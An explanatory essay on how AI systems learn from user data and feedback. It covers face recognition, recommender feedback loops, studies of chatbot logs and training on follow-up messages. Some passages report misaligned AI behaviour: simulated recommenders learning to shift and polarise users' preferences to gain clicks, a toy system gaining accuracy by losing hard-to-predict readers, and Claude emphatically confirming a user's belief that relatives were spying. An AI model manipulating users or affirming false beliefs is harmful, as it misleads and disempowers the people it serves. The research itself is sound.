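Facebook users tag their friends in photos so that people can find and share the pictures. In 2014, Facebook's researchers published a face-recognition system trained on 4.4 million labelled faces from the site, with 800 to 1,200 pictures of each of 4,030 people. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) write in *DeepFace* only that humans labelled the faces, with an error rate of about 3%. Photo tags are the most likely source, because hired annotators could not have named thousands of strangers.

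The network first learned to tell which of the 4,030 people a face belonged to. The researchers then removed the final layer, which named the person, and kept the list of numbers that the previous layer computed for each photo. Two photos of the same person tend to produce similar lists, even if that person never appeared in the training data, so a system trained on the names of a few thousand people could also compare the faces of others.

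In the standard test, the system judged whether each of 6,000 pairs of celebrity photos showed the same person. DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time, and people were right 97.53% of the time. DeepFace's score came from several networks combined, with some extra training on the test's own practice photos. A single network without that extra training scored 95.92%, which is a better measure of what DeepFace learned from the Facebook photos alone. When the researchers kept the same people but used only a tenth of the labeled photos, the error rate at naming them rose from 8.7% to 20.7%.

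In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. A template is a stored list of numbers that represents one person's face. Deleting it stops the service from recognising that person, but a trained network can compute a new template from any new photo.

### Everalbum and the order to delete its models

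A US regulator had addressed this difference between data and trained models earlier that year. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos and videos. In February 2017, the company added a feature that used face recognition to group pictures by who was in them and let users tag those people by name.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum switched this face recognition feature on for nearly all mobile users and gave them no way to turn it off. Users in the European Union and the US states of Illinois, Texas and Washington did have a choice. The legal news site JD Supra explains that only these places had laws on biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. According to the law firm Weil's summary of the complaint, Everalbum told users elsewhere that it would not apply face recognition unless they opted in, which was untrue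 for a time.

Everalbum also developed face recognition services, which it sold to other companies under the name Ever AI, later Paravision, for uses such as security, access control and payments. The lawyers Millar and Marshall recount the allegation that between September 2017 and August 2019 it combined users' pictures with millions of photos from public sources to build these services. Someone who had uploaded family pictures for safekeeping might have helped to train a system that controls who may enter a building. The FTC alleged that Everalbum kept users' pictures indefinitely after they closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them.

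NBC News exposed the business in 2019. As All Global News recounts, Everalbum had added a "limited mention" of the new use to its privacy policy only after journalists asked about it. The company closed the app in August 2020 and agreed a settlement that the FTC announced in January 2021 and made final that May. Everalbum had to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
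- the face data it had extracted from users who had not agreed to face recognition;
- the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos.

From then on, it also had to get express consent before using face recognition on users' pictures. The company settled, so no court tested the allegations.

Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, called the order "an important course correction". Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that he contrasted it with earlier settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep face-recognition technology they had improved with illegally obtained data. If the FTC had ordered Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company could have kept selling models trained on them. The order did not close the business. When the settlement was announced, MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reported that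 the company still offered face recognition under the name Paravision. It also remained free to train new models on photos it had permission to use.

### Pokémon Go scans

Consent is harder to judge when users share data knowingly but cannot foresee its uses. Pokémon Go, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real surroundings, offered players rewards for filming public places, such as a statue or a fountain, and uploading the scans. The University of Sydney's *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* dates this to a 2021 update and notes that players had to opt in. Players who upload scans are contributing to the game rather than reacting to it, so the scans are not feedback in the usual sense, but they raise the same questions about reuse.

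The game's developer, Niantic, used the scans to build a positioning system that uses a single picture to work out where a phone is and which way it is facing. In *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence*, two of its staff, Brachmann and Prisacariu (2024), describe the system as accurate to within centimetres. By then, users had scanned 10 million places, and Niantic was receiving about a million new scans a week. It had trained more than 50 million small neural networks, each for one place.

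A network that has learned only the front of a church cannot help someone standing behind it. Niantic therefore proposed a "large geospatial model" that would combine what all the local networks had learned. After learning from thousands of churches, it could make a good guess at the back of this one. Working from angles that no player had filmed would be a new ability rather than an improvement to the map. Brachmann and Prisacariu presented the model mostly as a plan. As early evidence, they offered a small research model that could work out the relative positions of two cameras even when they viewed a scene from opposite sides.

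404 Media headlined the news *Pokémon Go Players Have Unwittingly Trained AI to Navigate the World*. Niantic replied to such criticism that scanning was optional and that just walking around and playing did not train a model. It also told Game Developer (2024) that it had been building these models for five years. Both sides have a point, because a player can knowingly upload a video of a fountain without imagining that it will help steer a delivery robot.

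Niantic sold its games in 2025, and its mapping business continued as a separate company, Niantic Spatial. Gioino (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* that Coco Robotics was starting to use Niantic Spatial's positioning system in its roughly 1,000 delivery robots, which lose their way when tall buildings block GPS signals. Coco's chief executive said it was "very early" in the collaboration. Niantic Spatial said it had built its first positioning system from game scans, but the model now increasingly learned from its business customers' data.

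In December 2025, Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, a company that makes mapping software for defence, to help drones and people on the ground share locations without GPS. In June 2026, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* linked this to Pokémon Go players' scans. PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* reports that the company denied its scan data was part of the deal. But NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. …* (2026) reports that Niantic Spatial would not say whether it had trained the model for Vantor on those scans. It had earlier acknowledged using them for an "early version" of its model. The denial leaves open whether Vantor received a model trained on the scans, since Niantic Spatial could supply one without sharing the scans themselves.

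Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, told *Trouw* that the players had contributed to military applications, "perhaps minimally but still effectively". He added that it is hard to tell which parts of such a model came from the scans, because developers mix many datasets. An order like the one against Everalbum would be difficult to apply here without also deleting everything the model had learned from other sources.

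### Alexa's repairs from repeated requests

Amazon also deliberately reused what customers said to Alexa, its voice assistant, but the system learned some things that its engineers did not want. When Alexa misheard "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons", it could not find the band. Some customers gave up, while others, who only wanted to hear the music, repeated the request more clearly. Amazon used these second attempts to correct the request for everyone who later had the same problem.

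Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped together requests that came within 45 seconds of each other. A sequence counted as a failure if the customer said something like "stop" at the end, or gave up after Alexa could not help. Otherwise it counted as a success. For a request $s$ and a possible replacement $t$, they calculated

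$$\text{score}(t)=P(\text{success}\mid t)\times\sum_{n}P_n(t\mid s)$$

Here $P(\text{success}\mid t)$ is the probability that the sequence ends successfully right after $t$, and $P_n(t\mid s)$ is the probability that a customer who starts with $s$ reaches $t$ in $n$ steps. If 60% of customers who say $s$ go on to say $t$, and 90% of requests for $t$ succeed, the score is 0.54. If $s$ succeeds by itself only 10% of the time, and no other replacement scores higher, Alexa substitutes $t$ without asking.

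Amazon stored the substitutions in a table, updated it daily and applied it before Alexa interpreted the request. The weights of Alexa's speech and language models did not change, so engineers could read what the system had learned and delete a bad entry, which they cannot do with weights. In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the substitutions reduced failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after launch, substitutions that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1.

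One harmful replacement changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to a request for *Carter Four*, an earlier album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that in such cases the original request had been failing for a while, so customers settled for something similar. The log contained no complaint, and the system treated the substitute request as a correction.

A more serious problem appeared as Amazon kept retraining the system on new logs. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) give the example of customers who asked for the song "Team" by Lorde, which Alexa misheard as "theme". Once the system had learned the right substitution, they got the song the first time and stopped rephrasing, so the log recorded "play theme" as a successful request. At the next update, the system found nothing to repair and dropped the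 substitution. The failures returned, customers started rephrasing again, and the cycle repeated.

Treating every substitution as if the customer had made it caused the opposite error. If Alexa wrongly changed "play la da dee" to "play lady", the original request began to look faulty, although it had worked. The researchers instead compared how often a request succeeded with and without the substitution, and gave more weight to substitutions that helped. In their tests, the older system got worse with repeated retraining, while the new one improved. Amazon deployed the new version in 11 regions and six languages. Over nearly six weeks of A/B testing, it reduced failures by 23% to 31% compared with the old one, depending on the language.

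## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Amazon's repair system dropped a good correction because the correction had changed what customers said next. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, have this kind of problem all the time, because nearly every reaction they learn from is to something they picked.

A typical recommender predicts how a user would respond to each of many candidate items, combines those predictions into a score for each item and shows the highest-scoring ones. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like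 or comment on it. The system then logs what the user does and uses it as training data for later predictions.

A recommender system gets no direct evidence about items it does not show. If it wrongly predicts that a user loves jazz, it shows some jazz, the user scrolls past, and the system lowers its estimate of the user's interest. If it wrongly predicts that the user hates jazz, it shows none, so the log never contains anything that contradicts the prediction. Developers can have the system show some items mainly to find out how people react, but this exploration reduces clicks.

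### An urn with two equal items

The Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows how much a feedback loop can amplify chance differences. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The colours represent two equally good videos and each draw represents a view, so every view makes the same video more likely to come up again.

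The chance of drawing red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of red, blue, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order never matters, because the denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and so on, while the numerators count up from 1 separately for each colour. The probability of exactly $k$ reds in $n$ draws is therefore

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

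100 draws are equally likely to produce 0, 50 or 100 reds, each with probability 1/101. As the draws continue, red's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one run out of five, one of the two videos ends up with more than 90% of the views. Early draws affect the final share most. Once the urn holds 51 balls of each colour, red's final share will fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

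Anyone who compared total views would conclude that the winner was the better video. Comparing clicks per appearance would correct this mistake, since two equally good videos get the same rate. Exploration also helps, but slowly. If one draw in ten adds a red or blue ball by coin toss, regardless of what the urn holds, the shares drift back towards half each. But when the urn holds $N$ balls, each draw closes only a fraction $0.1/(N+1)$ of the expected gap between the shares and half, so the urn must grow to about a thousand times its size to halve that gap.

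### What likes reveal about people

Unlike the urn's log, a real log can reveal a great deal about the viewers. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States, along with profile details, survey answers and psychological test results. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked. They then compressed each row into at most 100 numbers, using a technique closely related to those in many recommenders, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict each trait from those numbers.

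Given two people, one from each group, the model could tell African Americans from white Americans 95% of the time, Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time and gay men from heterosexual men 88% of the time. It was only a little better than chance, at 60%, at predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. Few of these predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to use more popular likes, such as Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

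These percentages describe pairs of people and can mislead readers about how well the model would identify individuals. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled as gay. An accuracy of 88% on pairs is roughly what a test would achieve if it correctly flagged 80% of gay men and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. Among 1,000 men from this sample, such a test would flag about 34 gay men and 191 heterosexual men. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life.

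The study shows that compressed data about people's likes can still contain information about their traits. For sexual orientation, the researchers used only 30 numbers per person. They supplied the labels and trained a separate model on them, so the study does not show that Facebook's own recommender had inferred who was gay. But a recommender that compresses users' likes in order to predict clicks probably keeps much of the same information, even though no one designed it to. Anyone who has the recommender's numbers for each user, and already knows the traits of a few thousand users, could try to extract that information.

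### Simulated recommenders that change their users

The viewers in the urn example also never change their minds. Several researchers have studied what happens when recommendations alter people's tastes, and all the experiments in this part used simulated users. Simulation lets researchers see preferences directly, which they can't do with real people, and avoids the ethical problem of trying to manipulate real users. But every experiment assumed that recommendations change users. The results show what a learning system does when it can change users' tastes, but not how often this is possible in real products.

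*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes a user whose interest in a topic rises after each click and falls each time the user ignores it. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, so it is as likely to rise as fall. An interest of 1 gives a 73% chance, so it usually rises further, and an interest of −1 gives a 27% chance, so it usually falls further. A slight preference can therefore grow into an extreme one. The paper proves that interest will go to one extreme or the other if, on average, strong interests keep growing and strong dislikes keep deepening by more than some fixed amount. The proof doesn't cover people who get tired of a topic, as many do.

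They then compared several recommenders that showed a simulated user five items at a time. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn by trial and error. Random recommendations took the longest but eventually had the same effect. More accurate predictions made the problem worse, which creates a conflict for developers who judge recommenders by their accuracy. They propose limiting how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. Exploration was a less reliable remedy because it can help the system find the interests that grow fastest.

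A recommender can also improve its predictions by changing who uses it. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service in which showing an article increased interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. The system had to predict which article a reader would click, and it could do this by understanding readers better, making their interests more predictable, or losing readers who were hard to predict. When the researchers added the same kind of outer loop as in their prediction task, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. If the same thing happened in a real product, its ratings would improve as unhappy users left, even if the product was no better for anyone.

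Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on a system's intent. They imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations have no effect on users' preferences. If the real system makes a different recommendation from the imagined one in some situation, it is exploiting its influence over users.

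To test for this, they simulated users who each saw 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each post from the opposing side made the user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice.

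With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to test their reactions to left-wing and centrist material. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and then it switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. This strategy can increase total clicks. For example, thirty left-wing posts with a 40% chance of a click would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing posts got one click but raised the chance for the remaining twenty left-wing posts to 75%, the total would be 16.

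Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward to Q-learning. They take this as a sign that Q-learning settles on the harmful strategy even when a safer one would do nearly as well. However, about three of those ten random posts would come from the opposing side and would also polarise the user, so the comparison doesn't show that a recommender could do as well without changing its users' opinions.

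A developer would want to detect such effects before releasing a system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They also calculated the total value of the items users chose from each recommender, judged by three sets of preferences: those users held at the moment of each choice, those they started with, and those they would have developed if they had seen random items. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy.

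| What the recommender was trained for | Value by preferences at each choice | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column of numbers corresponds to ordinary engagement figures, and the system trained for long-term engagement looks best there. But the items users chose from it were worth nothing by the preferences they had at the start. The penalty largely fixes this, but it lowers engagement by about 30%, to below that of the system trained only for immediate clicks. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company would need a strong reason to accept it. These figures come from an experiment in which the researchers knew fully how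 the simulated users' preferences worked. When they instead used a model learned from past choices, the ranking of the long-term systems stayed the same.

YouTube and Meta have both worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so long-term training is a real concern. But a simulation can't show whether their systems have learned to shift users' preferences.

### Experiments with real feeds

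Milli and colleagues tested what Twitter's engagement-based ranking had come to favour. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and recorded the ten tweets that the algorithm ranked highest for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely tweets in the chronological feed varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The selected tweets were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents. Twitter had trained its ranking to predict engagement, and none of the ten signals measured anger. The covariance rule suggests how this could happen, since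 tweets with any trait that goes with more replies and retweets will rank higher. But the study compared whole feeds, so it can't show which signal was responsible.

Overall, people said they wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political choices less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it looked like a success by implicit feedback even though people's explicit answers suggested a mild failure.

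Explicit feedback also had a side effect. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person said they wanted them, anger and hostility fell. Most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. This result may not hold for a full feed because each person's pool of tweets was so small, but it is a reason not to treat what people say they want as a cure.

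*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing hostile posts changes how people feel about their political opponents. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. A language model identified posts that combined several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party and opposition to working with it. Some participants saw 91% less of this material than a control group, and others saw 23% more.

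In the 2024 version of the study by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. The estimates are uncertain, and the range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but these effects had faded by the final survey.

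The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment shows that a feed can affect people's feelings, but not that X's algorithm had learned to do so. Neither change had a significant effect on visits, time spent, reposts or likes, which may be the most troubling result for a company that relies on A/B tests. A test that measured only engagement could easily have missed the difference between a feed that warmed people towards their opponents and one that made them colder. Hostile political posts did not draw more engagement than other political posts, but political posts in general drew more than nonpolitical ones, so an algorithm could spread hostility simply by promoting politics.

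### The algorithm and people's own choices

Other evidence suggests that users themselves are the main cause of what they watch and believe. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook that attributed the narrowing in people's political reading more to their own choices than to the algorithm.

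*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes an attempt to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. The researchers had automated accounts watch the same videos as real people, so that YouTube's system would infer the same preferences for both. The bots then followed recommendations while the people kept choosing for themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*, the bots then watched less partisan material on average than the people they had copied. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video became more moderate after about 30 of them, though the homepage took longer to change. This suggests that people's own choices led them to partisan videos more than YouTube's recommendations did.

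In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how recommendations affect opinions (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). They manipulated recommendations to create the conditions that critics of YouTube fear, and found little effect. But the experiments took place on a custom-built site, where people watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. A feedback loop that takes months to change someone's opinions would not show up in that time.

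People's choices are also hard to separate from the algorithm's influence when earlier recommendations have shaped those choices. The histories that the YouTube bots copied included videos that YouTube had recommended. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of such lasting influence in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks.

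Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved people's opinions on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A follow looks like a deliberate choice in the log. It also shapes the chronological feed, so turning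 the algorithm off does not undo its earlier influence.

This helps explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Such experiments measure what happens when people stop using an algorithm that has already influenced them. Even on X, neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. The study also doesn't show whether the conservative lean came from user feedback or company decisions, although earlier research had found a similar lean in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform.

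These studies give good evidence that engagement signals can favour content nobody asked for, and some evidence that this has small effects on people's opinions. They also show that people's own preferences matter a great deal. None of them shows a real recommender learning to change its users to get more clicks later, as the simulated ones did.

### What carries over to chatbots

A recommender selects from existing items, while a chatbot composes its answer. Some newer systems, called generative recommenders, treat a person's history much as a language model treats text and produce the next item as the continuation. Such a system is still selecting if it outputs the name of a video in a catalogue, even though its design resembles a chatbot's. The concerns about chatbots also apply to it if it writes the advertisement or news summary itself.

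The prediction of private traits applies most easily to chatbots, because it depends only on the records. Conversations are likely to reveal at least as much as likes, and people often tell a chatbot directly what a recommender system would have to infer from their likes. The gap between engagement and what people say they want probably exists for chatbots too. A developer who rewards long conversations or frequent return visits could make the same mistake as one who rewards time spent on a tweet.

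The urn fits chatbots more loosely than recommenders. A recommender can keep a separate score for each video, but a chatbot uses the same weights for every answer, so habits compete for exposure rather than items. If a chatbot nearly always answers in bullet points, its developer can learn from ratings which lists people prefer, but very little about whether they would rather have a paragraph. The developer can find out by having the model write both and asking people to compare them.

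Feedback loops also tend to run more slowly in chatbots. A recommender can adjust to a click almost at once, but a chatbot's developer usually has to train and release a new version, which gives staff time to notice a problem. Users also rarely give explicit reactions, so a chatbot has far less data about each user than a video site does.

On the other hand, a chatbot can cause harms by composing text that a recommender can't cause by selecting items. A recommender can't show a conspiracy video that nobody has made, and a platform that finds a dangerous video can remove it for everyone. A chatbot can write a new argument for one reader in a private conversation, which leaves no shared item to remove. The user's request limits the chatbot somewhat, since someone who wants a spreadsheet formula gives it little opening to discuss politics, but people also talk to chatbots about their loneliness,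 medical worries and quarrels.

The simulations of tampering are a reason for concern about chatbots, not a forecast of what they will do. The strategy that Q-learning found took many steps to increase reward, so a chatbot would be unlikely to learn it unless its developer rewarded whole conversations or return visits.

Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to audit than recommender systems. Researchers could compare X's algorithm with the chronological feed that the platform already offered, but chatbots have no such baseline. The nearest equivalent is a copy of the model saved before the feedback training, and usually only the developer has one.

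## Studies of conversation logs and user edits

Outside researchers rarely get access to a chatbot's earlier checkpoints, but they can study its conversations, and most of their work uses two public collections. WildChat contains conversations, mostly about everyday tasks, that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, so its conversations are shorter and include more odd or badly defined requests.

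Some teams have only read these logs, while others have also trained models on them.

### Complaints and praise in public logs

Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted by hand and found feedback in about a third of usable LMSYS conversations. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4's labels for about 89,000 WildChat conversations, of which 12% were labeled as showing dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations message by message and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

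Part of the gap probably comes from the definition. Liu's team, like Don-Yehiya's, counted a request for missing information as feedback, and many follow-up questions in a long conversation could qualify. Automatic detection also introduces errors. Even with improved instructions, a language model found only 36% of the feedback that Liu's team had marked in full conversations. A developer who relies on such a detector trains on a minority of the feedback, and the feedback it misses may differ in kind from the feedback it finds.

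Complaints outnumber praise by about 15 to 1 in Don-Yehiya's automatically labelled LMSYS data and by a little over 2 to 1 in the WildChat labels. People may be complaining more than they used to. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, less than half the rate in LMSYS. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users now expect more and talk to chatbots more like they would to a person.

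Liu's team found that users were not mainly complaining about refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both logs and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

Praise was harder to interpret. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in LMSYS were jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model for going along so that it would continue. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written of all. Praise can therefore follow a good answer to a demanding request or an answer the developer never wanted. A developer who rewarded every praised answer in LMSYS would also reward compliance with harmful requests.

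### Conversations that could disempower users

Anthropic has examined a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, those in which users handed moral judgements to Claude, and those in which Claude took over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The paper calls this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

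A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three counts. Software grouped and summarized the results, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats. In a check, over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of the human label. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a mild case rated as moderate counts as agreement. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, so the rates are rough.

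According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for moral judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

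The false belief usually started with the user, who suggested that relatives or colleagues were spying on them. Claude agreed emphatically ("CONFIRMED"), and the user built a larger theory on that agreement.

Sharma's team also looked at how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three counts, and the pattern held across topics. The covariance result suggests that training on these ratings would make such answers more common, but only if the same link holds among different answers to one prompt. The study compared different conversations, so the higher ratings may instead come from people who seek reassurance and rate generously whatever answer they get.

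The pattern partly reversed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, or had adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. This drop follows almost automatically from how the cases were identified, because the researchers often recognised them by the user's regret, as in "I should have listened to my intuition". Users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still rated the conversation above average, because they didn't know anything had gone wrong. Ratings are therefore a poor safeguard against false beliefs, however harmful.

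Sharma's team also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, and the preference model picked the best from increasingly large sets. A strong preference for disempowering answers would have raised their share as the sets grew, but the share barely changed in either direction. The model therefore did not reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, but it didn't discourage disempowering answers either. The team did not test a preference model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the grader that classified the answers was inconsistent enough to hide a small effect.

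In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common over the year. The increase roughly followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, but it was gradual, which makes it weaker evidence that training made the problem worse. The mix of ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to report, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if those conversations haven't changed.

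### Learning from the next message

Most follow-up messages come without a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method called self-distillation, which is meant to make permanent the corrections a model can make after reading a complaint.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Training then goes through these steps:

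1. The algorithm splits the original answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. It looks up the probability that the model gave each token after the original prompt and the tokens before it.
3. It adds the complaint to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message which should guide the answer, and has the model score the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer.
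4. It subtracts one log-probability from the other to get each token's advantage:

$$A=\log p(\text{token}\mid \text{prompt, follow-up})-\log p(\text{token}\mid \text{prompt})$$

5. It adjusts the weights so that, given the original prompt alone, tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but only 3% when it also sees the complaint. The comma's advantage is $\ln(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3, so training sharply lowers its probability. If the probability of "YES" rises from 70% to 90%, its advantage is about +0.25. After training, the model is more likely to stop after one word when somebody asks for a yes or no.

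The method also limits the effect of irrelevant messages. Averaged over the tokens that the model might produce at a given point, the advantage is

$$\sum_t p(t\mid \text{prompt})\,\log\frac{p(t\mid \text{prompt, follow-up})}{p(t\mid \text{prompt})}=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gap between the two sets of predictions, is zero only if the follow-up changes nothing. When the researchers paired a request for an email with the follow-up "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero. Some changes of subject did produce small positive advantages, as if moving on were mild approval. A user who gives up on a wrong answer and asks about something else might therefore reinforce it slightly.

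The researchers trained several small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, containing about 50,000 exchanges, that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. The answers in them came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the small models learned from complaints about other models' work. The researchers also did a run with 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random. The table gives scores before and after training for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

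| Test | Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, judged by a model) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
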